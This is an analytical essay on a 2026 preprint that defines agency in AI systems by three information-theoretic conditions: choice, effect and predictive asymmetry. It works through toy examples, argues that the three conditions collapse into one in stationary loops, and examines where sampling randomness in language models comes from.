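# Choice, Effect and Predictive Asymmetry as Conditions for Agency in AI Systems

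## What are the three conditions, and what do they claim about AI systems?

Agency is the capacity to act, as a person does when throwing a stone, rather than only undergo what happens, as the stone does in the air. Philosophers have long disputed what makes the difference. In *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, a February 2026 preprint, Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues proposed to settle the question by measurement. They hold that a system has agency when its state leaves its actions open (choice), those actions change what happens next (effect), and predicting forward in time and inferring backward in time differ in difficulty (predictive asymmetry). They concluded that current AI systems, both reinforcement-learning agents and language models, have agency but not intelligence.

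This is an operational definition, which specifies what a researcher must measure to decide whether the term applies. Three of the five authors work at Semarx Research, a company in Alexandria, Virginia, and their main interest is engineering. They want a monitor that raises an alarm when a deployed AI system's interaction with its surroundings breaks down, and they built their definition of agency from the quantities such a monitor computes.

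### The loop of state, action and next state

The framework describes every system as a loop with three parts. S is the state or observation before acting, A is the action, and S' is the state or observation that follows.

Reinforcement learning fits this scheme easily. In this training method, a program tries out actions and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions from states, to collect more reward. Hafez and colleagues studied policies that control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. There, S is 17 numbers for the positions and velocities of the body and its joints, A is six torques, and S' is the same 17 measurements one time step later.

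S, A and S' need more interpretation when applied to a language model. The model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. In the dialogue experiments, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, conversed with larger commercial models that acted as teachers. S was all the text so far, A was Llama's reply, and S' was the teacher's next message. S and S' are therefore different kinds of thing here, since S grows with every turn and S' is always a single message.

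The researcher decides what counts as S, A and S' in a given system, and this decision is called the interface. The paper describes S in one place as the agent's internal state and in another as its observation, and the two can give different results. For example, a robot's camera image may leave its next movement open even though the full contents of its memory would determine it.

### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

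The conditions use three standard quantities from information theory. Entropy, written H(X), is the average uncertainty about X, in bits. If a language model has two possible next tokens and they are equally likely, the entropy is one bit, the same as for a fair coin. If their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, which is about 0.15 for the likely token and 3.32 for the unlikely one. Entropy is the average surprise, weighted by probability, so here it is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.47.

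Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Mutual information, MI(X;Y), is how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X.

Suppose an assistant can reply only "yes" or "no", and half of its users' messages lean towards yes and half towards no. It gives the matching reply with probability 0.9 and the other reply with probability 0.1. Overall, yes and no are equally common, so the entropy of the replies, H(A), is one bit. Once the message is known, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, so the remaining entropy, H(A|S), is 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the mutual information between message and reply, MI(S;A).

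### The conditions

Hafez and colleagues state that a system exhibits agency when its action variable meets three conditions:

- Choice: H(A|S) > 0. The state does not fully determine the action.
- Effect: MI(A;S'|S) > 0. The action carries information about the next state that the present state does not.
- Asymmetry: ΔH ≠ 0. Uncertainty about the outcome, given state and action, differs from uncertainty about state and action, given the outcome.

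The toy assistant meets the choice condition because 0.47 bits of uncertainty about its reply remain when the message is known. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off at 19 or above does not meet it, because the reading determines the action and H(A|S) is therefore zero.

The important part of the effect condition is "given S". Many things correlate with what comes next only because both depend on the present state, and conditioning on S removes that correlation. Suppose the toy assistant's user always leans, in the next message, towards the assistant's last reply. The user's earlier message would give an observer some idea of the next one, but the reply removes the remaining uncertainty, which is again 0.47 bits. A machine that rolls dice in an empty room meets the choice condition but not the effect condition.

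Asymmetry needs two further definitions. Forward uncertainty, H_f = H(S'|S,A), is what remains unknown about the outcome when state and action are known. Backward uncertainty, H_b = H(S,A|S'), is what remains unknown about state and action when only the outcome is known. Predictive asymmetry is the difference:

ΔH = H_f − H_b

For the toy assistant, H_f is zero because the reply fixes the user's next message. Backward inference leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, because a message that leans towards yes shows that the last reply was "yes", but not whether the user already leaned that way or the assistant gave its one-in-ten contrary answer. ΔH is therefore −0.47. The same figure appears under all three conditions, partly because the example is so simple and partly because the three quantities are algebraically related.

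By this formula, a negative ΔH means that backward uncertainty is larger than forward uncertainty. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (Hafez, Reid and Nazeri, 2026), on reinforcement learning, instead takes a negative value to mean that forward prediction is more uncertain, and *Bi-Predictability* (Hafez and Nazeri, 2026), on dialogue, does the same in a table note. Both are companion papers from the same group and define ΔH exactly as above, so this reading must be a mistake.

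The argument linking predictive asymmetry to agency starts from the double pendulum, a physical system that nobody would call an agent. It consists of two rods hinged end to end, and its motion can be chaotic but follows fixed laws. Hafez and colleagues simulated it without an action variable and found that predicting the next state from the present one was almost exactly as hard as inferring the present state from the next. They treat this balance as the mark of physics without agency. They argue that adding actions typically upsets the balance, because different combinations of state and action can produce the same outcome, so the outcome alone doesn't show which combination produced it.

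Choice means that the system can select among alternatives, and effect means that the alternatives matter. Hafez and colleagues call these two conditions "structural". They call the third, asymmetry, "diagnostic", meaning that it indicates an intervention with a direction. This distinction is awkward for a definition. Fever is diagnostic of infection, but it isn't part of the definition of infection, since some infections occur without fever and some fevers have other causes. If asymmetry is a symptom of agency in the same way, then choice and effect define agency and asymmetry is evidence of it. If asymmetry is part of the definition, a system with choice and effect would not be an agent if its forward and backward uncertainties happened to balance. Hafez and colleagues commit themselves to the second reading by listing asymmetry as a condition, but the label "diagnostic" fits the first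 better.

### Bi-predictability

One more quantity runs through the framework. Bi-predictability, P, is the share of the loop's total uncertainty that state and action on one side, and outcome on the other, have in common:

P = MI(S,A;S') / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S')]

P is zero when state and action carry no information about the outcome. It cannot exceed one half in any classical system, because the mutual information between two things is never greater than the entropy of either. The numerator is therefore at most H(S') and also at most H(S) + H(A). These two amounts add up to the denominator, and the smaller of two amounts is never more than half their sum. Informally, even when each side perfectly determines the other, the denominator counts the shared information twice. For entangled quantum systems, the authors derive a ceiling of one.

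In the toy assistant, S, A and S' each have one bit, and state and action together account for the whole bit in S', so P is one third. The numerator of P is the sum of MI(S;S') and MI(A;S'|S), which are 0.53 and 0.47 bits in this case. The first measures how much the present state alone predicts about the next, and the second is the quantity in the effect condition. Hafez and colleagues describe them as the environment's passive predictability and the agent's "active causal contribution".

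The broader thesis of Hafez and colleagues is that P drops below the classical ceiling when an agent's actions respond to what it observes. They call this "the informational cost of agency" in their paper of that name, and explain that the dependence of actions on observations uses up part of the uncertainty budget before any outcome occurs. P is not part of any of the three agency conditions. In their theory, a low P is a consequence of agency, and they use P in a definition only for intelligence.

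### The case for defining agency this way

The practical argument for these quantities is that a monitor can compute them using only copies of the observations, actions and outcomes. It does not need the model's weights or internal activations, a reward signal, or a judgement about what the words in a conversation mean. This matters for commercial language models, which outsiders can often use only through an interface that accepts and returns text. Hafez and colleagues add, in the reinforcement-learning paper, that the procedure applies to any system expressible as a loop of S, A and S'. Researchers can then apply the same criteria to a robot and a chatbot without first agreeing on whether either has beliefs or desires.

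Hafez and colleagues also contrast their approach with older measures. One well-known example, empowerment, is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions could convey to its later observations. Other theories describe an agent as a system that works to reduce its prediction errors. Hafez and colleagues object that each of these follows influence in only one direction, from agent to environment or from environment to agent, while their approach covers both. That is a fair description of P and ΔH, but it is less clearly true of the effect condition, whose formula, MI(A;S'|S), also runs one way, from action to outcome. The companion paper uses the same expression to explain empowerment, though empowerment takes the maximum over possible ways of acting, while the effect condition uses the way the agent actually acts.

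Generality also has drawbacks. The formulas apply to variables with a finite number of distinct values, but HalfCheetah yields 40 continuous numbers at every step. Hafez and colleagues sorted each number into one of three bins and then grouped the results by body part, so they measured a much coarser system than the one in the simulator. They acknowledge that the quality of the estimates depends on such decisions, and leave a formal test of how far the results depend on them to future work. The conditions also set no minimum size. Choice and effect only have to be above zero, and asymmetry only has to differ from zero, so a very slight randomness with a very slight influence is enough.

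### Agency without intelligence

In this framework, agency is the ability to intervene, and intelligence is the ability to manage how well those interventions work. Hafez and colleagues say that intelligence requires learning, self-monitoring and adaptation. Learning raises MI(S,A;S'), so that states and actions predict outcomes better. Self-monitoring means measuring and regulating P over time. Adaptation means expanding or reorganising the sets of states, actions and outcomes, which changes what the system can represent, do and bring about. For example, a robot learns when it practises with its existing gripper, and it would adapt if it noticed that the gripper was failing and fitted itself with a new sensor.

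The authors then give a yes or no for each kind of system.

| Condition | Reinforcement-learning agent | Language model in dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Yes: its policy is random to some degree | Yes: sampling at a temperature above zero |
| Effect | Yes: its actions influence outcomes | Yes: its replies influence later context |
| Asymmetry | Yes: ΔH is negative | Yes: ΔH is negative |
| Learning | Yes: training to maximise reward | Yes: training to predict the next token |
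| Self-monitoring | No: it does not compute P | No: it does not compute P |
| Adaptation | No: designers fix its states, actions and outcomes | No: designers and users fix its vocabulary and generation settings |

The paper doesn't support all twelve verdicts in the same way. It cites measurements for asymmetry. For choice and effect, it argues only that the policies are random and that actions influence outcomes, and it reports no value for H(A|S) or MI(A;S'|S). These reasons are plausible, but the definition's appeal is that it can be measured, so the paper should report the measurements. The "yes" for learning is based on the systems' training. The policies were frozen during the HalfCheetah tests, so the systems were no longer learning when they were observed.

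Current AI fails the self-monitoring condition almost automatically, because P is a measure introduced by the paper, and a system that nobody designed to compute it will not do so. People do not compute it either, at least not knowingly. The paper cites the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, as a biological precedent because it receives copies of both sensory signals and motor commands, but explicitly does not claim that it calculates anything like P. The finding that current AI lacks intelligence therefore shows little about it beyond the fact that it does not compute P and that people set its inputs and outputs. The finding that it has agency is more substantive, because the three agency conditions do not refer to any device invented for the paper.

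### Later versions

A later version of *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, on the preprint server Research Square, has a new abstract that describes agency as "the capacity to choose actions that affect outcomes". This covers choice and effect but doesn't mention asymmetry. Abstracts leave things out, so the omission does not prove that the condition has been dropped, but it is what one would expect if asymmetry had been a symptom all along. The abstract is also looser about intelligence, which now requires monitoring whether the quality of the interaction is degrading and adapting when it does. A system that tracked this with a measure other than P could satisfy that wording and still fail the February version's.

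The dialogue paper has changed more. Hafez and Nazeri first built it around P and ΔH, but they use neither in their autumn 2026 revision. They keep MI(A;S'|S), the quantity in the effect condition, and divide it by H(S'|S) to get the share of the remaining uncertainty about the next message that the reply removes. They also decline to interpret the result causally because, they say, causal claims would need interventions or further assumptions. The February paper had called MI(A;S'|S) the agent's causal contribution.

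### Necessary or sufficient

A condition is necessary for something if the thing cannot occur without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the thing by itself. Oxygen is necessary for an ordinary wood fire but not sufficient, because logs can sit in air without burning. Hafez and colleagues write that a system "exhibits agency when" the three conditions hold. Read in the ordinary way, this makes the conditions jointly sufficient, so any system that meets all three is an agent. Since the sentence is presented as a definition, they presumably also mean that each condition is necessary, so a system that fails any of them is not an agent.

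The paper's verdicts on AI depend on the claim that the three conditions are sufficient for agency. If they are sufficient, language models that meet them have agency. If they are merely necessary, they can still rule out systems that fail them, such as the thermostat, but a reader could accept every measurement in the paper and conclude only that language models remain candidates for agency.

A critic could challenge the claim that the three conditions are necessary by finding an agent that fails one, such as a chess program that wins but always plays the same move in the same position. Challenging the claim that they are sufficient would take something that meets all three but is plainly not an agent. The toy assistant is a candidate, because it needs only a weighted coin and a user who goes along with every result, yet it meets the conditions for choice, effect and asymmetry with 0.47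 bits each.

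## Are the three conditions independent of one another?

The toy assistant scored 0.47 bits on each of the three conditions because of how the conditions are defined. Hafez and colleagues list choice, effect and asymmetry as if each could rule out systems that pass the other two, but they do not work out how the three are related. Their definitions imply that the three reduce to a single condition in a stationary loop, meaning one whose statistics do not change over time. The derivations that follow are new and do not appear in the paper.

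### Effect requires choice

Mutual information is symmetric, so the quantity in the effect condition also measures how much the next state tells an observer about the action, when the observer already knows the present state:

MI(A;S'|S) = H(A|S) − H(A|S,S')

The identity is standard, and *Quantifying 'causality' in complex systems* (2013) gives its general form. The last term is an entropy and cannot be negative, so effect cannot exceed choice. If the state fixes the action, H(A|S) is zero, and effect is zero too. Every system that meets the effect condition therefore meets the choice condition, and removing choice from Hafez and colleagues' definition would not change which systems count as agents. The reverse does not hold, since the machine that rolls dice in an empty room has choice without effect.

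A thermostat that follows its reading exactly therefore scores zero on effect, even though it heats the house. Other deterministic controllers also score zero, and they are common in reinforcement learning research. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) models the agent as a fixed function from states to actions, and *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) makes its trained policies deterministic, which sets H(A|S) to zero.

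Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, describe a controller that can either flip a single bit or leave it alone. The controller reads the bit and flips it only if it is 1, so the bit always ends at 0. This control is perfect, yet choice and effect are both zero because the reading determines the action. If the controller instead tosses a fair coin to decide, choice and effect both rise to one bit, the maximum for two possible actions. But Touchette and Lloyd show that without a reading, flipping or leaving the bit cannot make its final value any less uncertain than its initial value.

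Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) point out this weakness in *Quantifying causal influences*. Conditional mutual information must be zero when a cause copies the variable being conditioned on, however strongly the cause influences its effect. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) gives an example with adjustable coupling. The quantity is correctly zero when there is no coupling, but it falls back to zero when one variable completely determines the other, where a measure of causal influence should be highest.

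This problem can be fixed by computing the same conditional mutual information as though the device picked every action with equal probability, whatever its real policy. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) did this in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* to detect when a robot arm is in a position to move an object. With this method, a thermostat would score above zero, since switching the heating on or off changes the room's temperature. But effect would no longer imply choice, and it would describe what a device's actions could do, which Janzing and colleagues call potential influence, rather than only what they do in practice.

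### Asymmetry compares two entropies

Forward and backward uncertainty both start from the total uncertainty about state, action and outcome together, H(S,A,S'). Forward uncertainty is the part of the total that remains after one subtracts the uncertainty about state and action. Backward uncertainty is the part that remains after one subtracts the uncertainty about the outcome:

H_f = H(S,A,S') − H(S,A)

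H_b = H(S,A,S') − H(S')

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one cancels the total:

ΔH = H(S') − H(S,A)

ΔH compares how varied the outcomes are with how varied the combinations of state and action are. It does not depend on which outcome followed which combination. Suppose an engineer takes a long log of a robot's behaviour and shuffles the column of outcomes, so that each is paired with a random state and action. The shuffle removes all evidence of the robot's influence, and P falls to roughly zero, but ΔH does not change. H_f and H_b each depend on the link between action and outcome, but the shuffle raises both by the same amount, so their difference stays the same. ΔH alone therefore cannot show whether there is any coupling, although Hafez and colleagues write that it "reveals where the coupling breaks".

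Predictive asymmetry can arise in either direction without an agent. In physics, *Limits on Inferring the Past* (Rupprecht and Vural, 2018) proved the version of this formula without actions, in which the gap between forward and backward uncertainty equals the change in the system's entropy, ΔH = H(S') − H(S). When particles gather in one place, ΔH is negative, and an observer can say more about where they will be than about where they came from. When particles start close together and spread out, ΔH is positive, and the past is easier to infer than the future.

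### In a stationary loop, asymmetry is choice

The uncertainty about state and action together is the uncertainty about the state plus whatever uncertainty about the action then remains, so H(S,A) = H(S) + H(A|S). Substituting this into the formula gives

ΔH = [H(S') − H(S)] − H(A|S)

The bracket is the change in uncertainty about the state over one step. In a stationary loop, S and S' have the same distribution, so the bracket is zero and

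ΔH = −H(A|S)

Asymmetry is then the negative of choice, so a system meets one condition exactly when it meets the other. Since effect implies choice, effect alone implies all three conditions, and the definition of agency reduces to MI(A;S'|S) > 0.

This explains the toy assistant's scores. The user's messages are half "yes" and half "no" both before and after the reply, so the loop is stationary, and since choice is 0.47, ΔH must be −0.47. Effect is also 0.47 because the user's next message completely reveals the assistant's reply, which makes H(A|S,S') zero.

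Actions upset the balance because forward prediction has to identify only the outcome, while backward inference has to identify both the state and the action. If both tasks concerned only states, the comparison would be between H(S'|S) and H(S|S'), which are equal in every stationary loop, with or without an agent. Ellison, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2009), in *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present*, proved the same for whole sequences in a stationary process, where the best prediction of the future and the best inference about the past are equally accurate, though they can require different amounts of memory. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) accordingly describes the time reversal of such a process as "not particularly interesting" in informational terms. One would therefore expect any passive system with steady statistics, even a noisy one, to show the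 balance that Hafez and colleagues found in the double pendulum, so their finding is weak evidence for a special connection between asymmetry and agency.

### Four small systems

A few systems that are simple enough to work out by hand show where the conditions coincide and where they separate.

- Coin toggle: a lamp is on or off with equal probability. A device tosses a fair coin and presses the lamp's switch if the coin lands heads. In symbols, S' = S XOR A, which means that the lamp changes exactly when A is 1.
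- Deterministic toggle: a device reads the lamp and sends the command "off" if it is on and "on" if it is off. The state fixes the command (A = S), and the lamp always changes (S' = 1 − S).
- Passive merging: a ball starts on one of four ledges with equal probability and rolls into one of two cups, each of which lies below two of the ledges. There is no action.
- Recorder: the state is a random bit, the action is another random bit that is independent of it, and the next state stores both.

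| System | Stationary? | Choice, H(A\|S) | Effect, MI(A;S'\|S) | Asymmetry, ΔH | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toggle | Yes | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1/3 |
| Deterministic toggle | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Passive merging | No | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1/3 |
| Recorder | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The coin toggle, a coin wired to a light switch, meets all three conditions. Unlike the toy assistant, which answered its user, it does not check whether the lamp is on. Anyone who accepts the three conditions as sufficient must still accept that it is an agent.

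The deterministic toggle takes account of the lamp, but it fails every condition, partly because the command and the lamp's state never vary separately. Someone who only watched could not tell whether the commands change the lamp or the lamp alternates by itself and the commands do nothing. The zero for effect fairly summarizes what such an observer could learn, but it does not establish whether the commands change the lamp.

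In passive merging, ΔH is −1, as it is for the coin toggle. Four starting points lead to two endings, so knowing the ending leaves one bit of uncertainty about the start. Hafez and colleagues attribute asymmetry to actions, but different states can also lead to the same outcome without any action. Many ordinary physical processes that settle down have this property at the level where people describe them.

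The recorder is the reverse case, with a full bit each of choice and effect but no asymmetry. Uncertainty about the state grows from one bit to two, and this growth cancels the bit of choice in the formula for ΔH. Under the definition, the recorder therefore lacks agency and the coin toggle has it. The main difference between them is that the recorder keeps a trace of the old state and the action, while the coin toggle overwrites them. It would be strange if a system could lose its agency by keeping better records. A recorder with limited memory also cannot keep everything forever. Once a language model's context is full, for example, the system has to discard something to store something new, and the asymmetry returns.

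### Can a system with actions reach the ceiling on P?

Hafez and colleagues accept that the classical ceiling of one half on bi-predictability (P) applies in principle to systems with actions, but they say that an action variable makes it "unattainable" in practice. The recorder reaches this ceiling. Its state S and action A have one bit each, its outcome S' has two, and S and A together determine both bits of S', so P = 2/4.

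The recorder meets every condition the paper lists for a system to reach the ceiling. State and action together determine the outcome, and the outcome identifies both. The action does not duplicate the state, the entropies on the two sides balance, and the outcome has enough possible values to distinguish all four combinations.

A short calculation shows what keeps other systems below one half. Let C stand for the denominator of P, H(S) + H(A) + H(S'). The shared information MI(S,A;S') falls short of H(S') by H_f, and it falls short of H(S,A) by H_b. H(S,A) in turn falls short of H(S) + H(A) by MI(S;A), the information that state and action share. Adding the shortfalls gives C − 2·MI(S,A;S') = H_f + H_b + MI(S;A), and therefore

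P = 1/2 − [H_f + H_b + MI(S;A)] / 2C

In *The Informational Cost of Agency*, Hafez and colleagues make the narrower claim that responsive agents must fall below one half. This is correct because any dependence of actions on observations makes the term MI(S;A) positive. The recorder is not a counterexample because its action does not depend on the state.

However, the same paper treats a value of about one third as a signature of agency, after finding an average of 0.33 across 21 trained HalfCheetah policies. Three of the four small systems have a value of exactly one third. In the deterministic toggle, state and action duplicate each other. In the coin toggle, the final lamp setting does not reveal what happened before. In passive merging, two ledges lead to each cup, so the cup does not reveal the starting ledge. Of these three systems, only the deterministic toggle is responsive, and it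 is not an agent by the February definition.

The claim that actions put the ceiling out of reach does hold for stationary loops. There, MI(S,A;S') can be at most H(S'), which equals H(S), and the denominator is 2H(S) + H(A). So

P ≤ H(S) / [2H(S) + H(A)]

This is below one half whenever H(A) is above zero. If actions are as varied as states, the limit is one third, and a loop reaches it when state and action fully determine the outcome. The limit depends on H(A), the overall variety of the actions, and not on H(A|S), the variety that remains once the state is known. The deterministic toggle, which has no choice, has the same limit as the coin toggle. The reduction in P therefore comes from having more than one action, whether or not the system has any freedom in selecting among them.

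### Does it matter if asymmetry is only a diagnostic sign?

Hafez and colleagues have a reasonable reply to this. They call asymmetry diagnostic, and a diagnostic sign is supposed to occur with what it indicates. Also, asymmetry and choice are strictly identical only in stationary loops, and real systems are often not stationary. Robots wear out and conversations change subject, so in practice ΔH can contain something that choice does not.

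By the formula above, that something is the change in uncertainty about the state, H(S') − H(S). This change is also the whole of ΔH for gathering particles and for the ball that rolls into a cup, so it cannot count as a sign of agency. It also averages out to zero in the long run if a loop has a finite number of states and each S' becomes the next S. In such a loop, the successive changes add up to the final entropy minus the initial entropy, which can never exceed the logarithm of the number of states, so their average shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. The long-run average of ΔH is therefore minus the average of H(A|S), even if the system never becomes stationary.

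The way Hafez and colleagues measured asymmetry in HalfCheetah ties it closely to choice. They estimated all entropies from windows of 300 consecutive time steps. Within one window, S covers measurements 1 to 300 and S' covers measurements 2 to 301, so they share 299 measurements. If S and S' went into the same bins, their entropies can differ by only a few hundredths of a bit, however much the runner's behaviour changes during the window. The reported average ΔH, −0.56, must then be almost exactly −H(A|S) for the binned data. The paper gives no separate figure for choice, but its asymmetry figure is in effect a measure of choice, so the two conditions do not provide independent evidence for agency here.

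This argument does not apply to the dialogue experiments, because S' there is only the teacher's latest message and does not become the next S. But the general formula still applies to them, and it compares the variety in one message with the joint variety in the whole conversation and a reply, so a negative result would be unsurprising whether or not the model is an agent.

It is also unclear what asymmetry is supposed to indicate. Hafez and colleagues say it indicates "directional intervention", which sounds more like effect than choice. Suppose the earlier machine that rolls dice in an empty room rolls one fair die, while a lamp in the room, equally likely to be on or off, never changes. Choice is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, and effect is zero. The loop is stationary, so ΔH is −2.58, a larger asymmetry than in any of the four small systems, although the die changes nothing. In a stationary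 loop, ΔH is always the negative of choice, so it adds no information once choice has been measured.

Hafez and colleagues could take their own label literally and remove asymmetry from the definition. The recorder would then qualify as an agent, so keeping records would at least no longer count against a system. But because effect implies choice, the definition would reduce to effect alone, and the coin toggle would still satisfy it.

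## Where does the randomness in a model's output come from?

Language models meet the choice condition only if something outside S influences their replies. In ordinary use, this outside influence is a pseudo-random number that the software draws once for each token.

### One token, step by step

The model first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It divides each score z by the temperature T, raises e to the result, and rescales so that everything adds up to one:

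p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A model with a vocabulary of three tokens might give "tea", "coffee" and "water" scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the text "Would you like some". At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.665 gives "tea", one from 0.665 to 0.910 gives "coffee", and a higher one gives "water". Lowering the temperature to 0.5 widens the gaps between the scores and raises the probability of "tea" to 0.867, so a draw of 0.7 gives "tea" instead of "coffee".

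Two other common settings discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Greedy decoding, which users usually get by setting the temperature to zero, skips the draw and always takes the highest-scoring token. If this is the only context the model is given, H(A|S) is the entropy of this one step.

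| Setting | "tea" | "coffee" | "water" | H(A\|S), bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.20 |
| T = 1, top-k with k = 2 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | 0.84 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.64 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Top-p with p = 0.6 would also give zero at a temperature of 1, since "tea" alone reaches 0.6. Hafez and colleagues say that language models have choice because they sample at a temperature above zero, but a temperature above zero is therefore not quite enough.

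A reply's H(A|S) is the sum of its tokens' entropies, averaged over the replies the model might give. Most tokens contribute almost nothing. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B answer mathematics competition questions at a temperature of 1 and computed the entropy of more than a million tokens. It was below 0.01 for about half of them and above 0.672 for only a fifth. The uncertain tokens were often words such as "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning could change direction. The nearly certain tokens were often word endings or fragments of code. An entropy below 0.01 means that the most likely token has a probability of at least 0.99, so a top-p setting of 0.95 would remove all randomness from those tokens.

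### Is the seed part of the state?

A pseudo-random number generator is an ordinary deterministic program. It starts from a number called the seed and computes a long sequence that looks random to anyone who doesn't know the seed. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that a language model's output is therefore a deterministic function of the weights, the context, the decoding settings, the numerical behaviour of the hardware and the internal state of the generator.

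The argument goes token by token. Two copies of a model with the same context compute the same probabilities. If their random number generators are also in the same state, they draw the same number and produce the same token. Both contexts then grow by that token and both generators advance one step, so the copies are again in identical states and the same reasoning applies to every later token.

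Let R stand for the state of the generator. Then H(A|S,R) is zero, and the identity for mutual information from the previous section gives

H(A|S) = MI(A;R|S)

The model's choice, measured in bits, is entirely information about the generator. The model meets the choice condition if S excludes R. Including R makes it fail that condition, and with it the effect condition, even though its output is the same.

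Including the generator in S and leaving it out are both defensible. It could be left out because the person talking to a chatbot cannot see it and it has nothing to do with the subject of the conversation. In Hydari and Iqbal's own model of an AI agent, the state consists of the goal, the conversation, the memory, the tools and the environment, and the generator has a separate symbol. But the February paper describes S in two ways, one of which is the agent's internal state. That description includes the generator, because the generator's state sits in the same computer's memory as everything else the program needs for its next token. Under this reading, no language model that samples with a pseudo-random generator meets the definition of agency.

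In Hydari and Iqbal's example, the draw of the next token determines whether a customer-support agent looks up an order, escalates the case, asks a question or refuses the request. At a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the order with probability 0.64 and escalates with probability 0.20. Whether such a draw is a choice is a separate question. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that this randomness counts against the agency of language-model agents, because theories of agency usually presuppose consistent behaviour under identical conditions.

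### Different answers at temperature zero

Greedy decoding doesn't sample, so H(A|S) should be zero, but on real servers it often isn't. The best-documented case is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025. They gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

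All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 that he was born in "New York City". The entropy of that token is about 0.07 bits. The answers diverged further after that, and based on the published counts, the entropy of the complete answer is between 4.1 and 6.2 bits.

Rounding can make a model's output vary even when the prompt stays the same. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and when the batch size changes, the software splits up its sums differently. This slightly changes the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. If two tokens are nearly tied,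 the change can affect which one scores highest, and every later token then has a different context.

A language model's computation gives identical results whenever the whole batch is identical, so He and his colleagues reject the explanation many engineers had given, that the randomness comes from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. They rewrote the relevant routines so that the order of addition no longer depends on batch size, and all 1,000 answers then came out the same. The new routines are slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of them, compared with 26 seconds normally.

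If S is the text of the conversation, H(A|S) here depends on how busy the server is. The same model with the same settings would have choice during the day, when traffic varies, but none at night if it handled every request alone. It would be odd for a model to gain agency because other people are using the server. If S also includes the other users' requests, H(A|S) is zero at all hours.

### Randomness from a coarse description

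Randomness can arise in a model's output without rounding error or a random number generator, just because the person keeping the log records the state less finely than the device reads it.

Suppose the thermostat from the first section, which heats below 19 degrees, measures temperature to a tenth of a degree, and its log rounds each reading to the nearest whole degree. Suppose also that every reading from 17.5 to 20.4 is equally common. The heating is always on when the logged value is 18 and always off when it is 20. A logged value of 19 covers readings from 18.5 to 19.4, and the heating is on for half of those. The action therefore has one bit of uncertainty for a third of the entries and none for the rest, so H(A|S) is 0.33 bits and the thermostat now meets the choice condition.

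Merging states in this way cannot lower H(A|S), because knowing less about the state cannot make the action easier to predict. It raises H(A|S) whenever the lost detail affected what the device did. As with the seed, the whole 0.33 bits is information about something S leaves out, in this case the tenths of a degree. The binning in the HalfCheetah experiments also merged states, so even a controller with no randomness could have scored above zero.

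### When does a good policy need randomness?

The Markov decision process is the standard model in reinforcement learning theory for decisions made in stages. At each step the agent sees the complete state and picks an action, and the probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on that state and action. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) notes that if there are finitely many states and actions, there is always an optimal policy that uses no randomness.

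An agent gains nothing by randomising between actions, because an average cannot be higher than the largest number in it. Each action in a given state has a value, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts optimally from then on. If one action is worth 10 and another 8, a policy that takes the first 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time gets 9.8 on average, while always taking the first gets 10. Since the future depends only on the present state, the agent can choose the best action in each state separately. If several actions tie for best, it can randomise among them without loss.

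An agent that solves such a problem perfectly may therefore have H(A|S) = 0 and fail to meet Hafez and colleagues' definition, while a version that sometimes takes the worse action meets it.

Randomness can help when the agent cannot see the whole state. For example, a robot may start at one end of a three-cell corridor with a charger in the middle cell. The two ends look the same. If the robot has no memory and always goes left, it will never reach the charger from the left end, because it keeps bumping into the wall. If it tosses a coin at every step to choose its direction, it reaches the charger in two steps on average. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) gives a similar example, in which the best policy needs either randomness or memory. Memory works better in the corridor, where a robot that tries left and then, if it is still at an end, goes right needs 1.5 steps on average.

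*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) proves a further limit on the benefit. When an observation can come from only one state, a memoryless policy can respond to it deterministically without losing any reward. Randomness is useful only when the observation is ambiguous, so a better sensor would reduce the amount of choice the robot needs.

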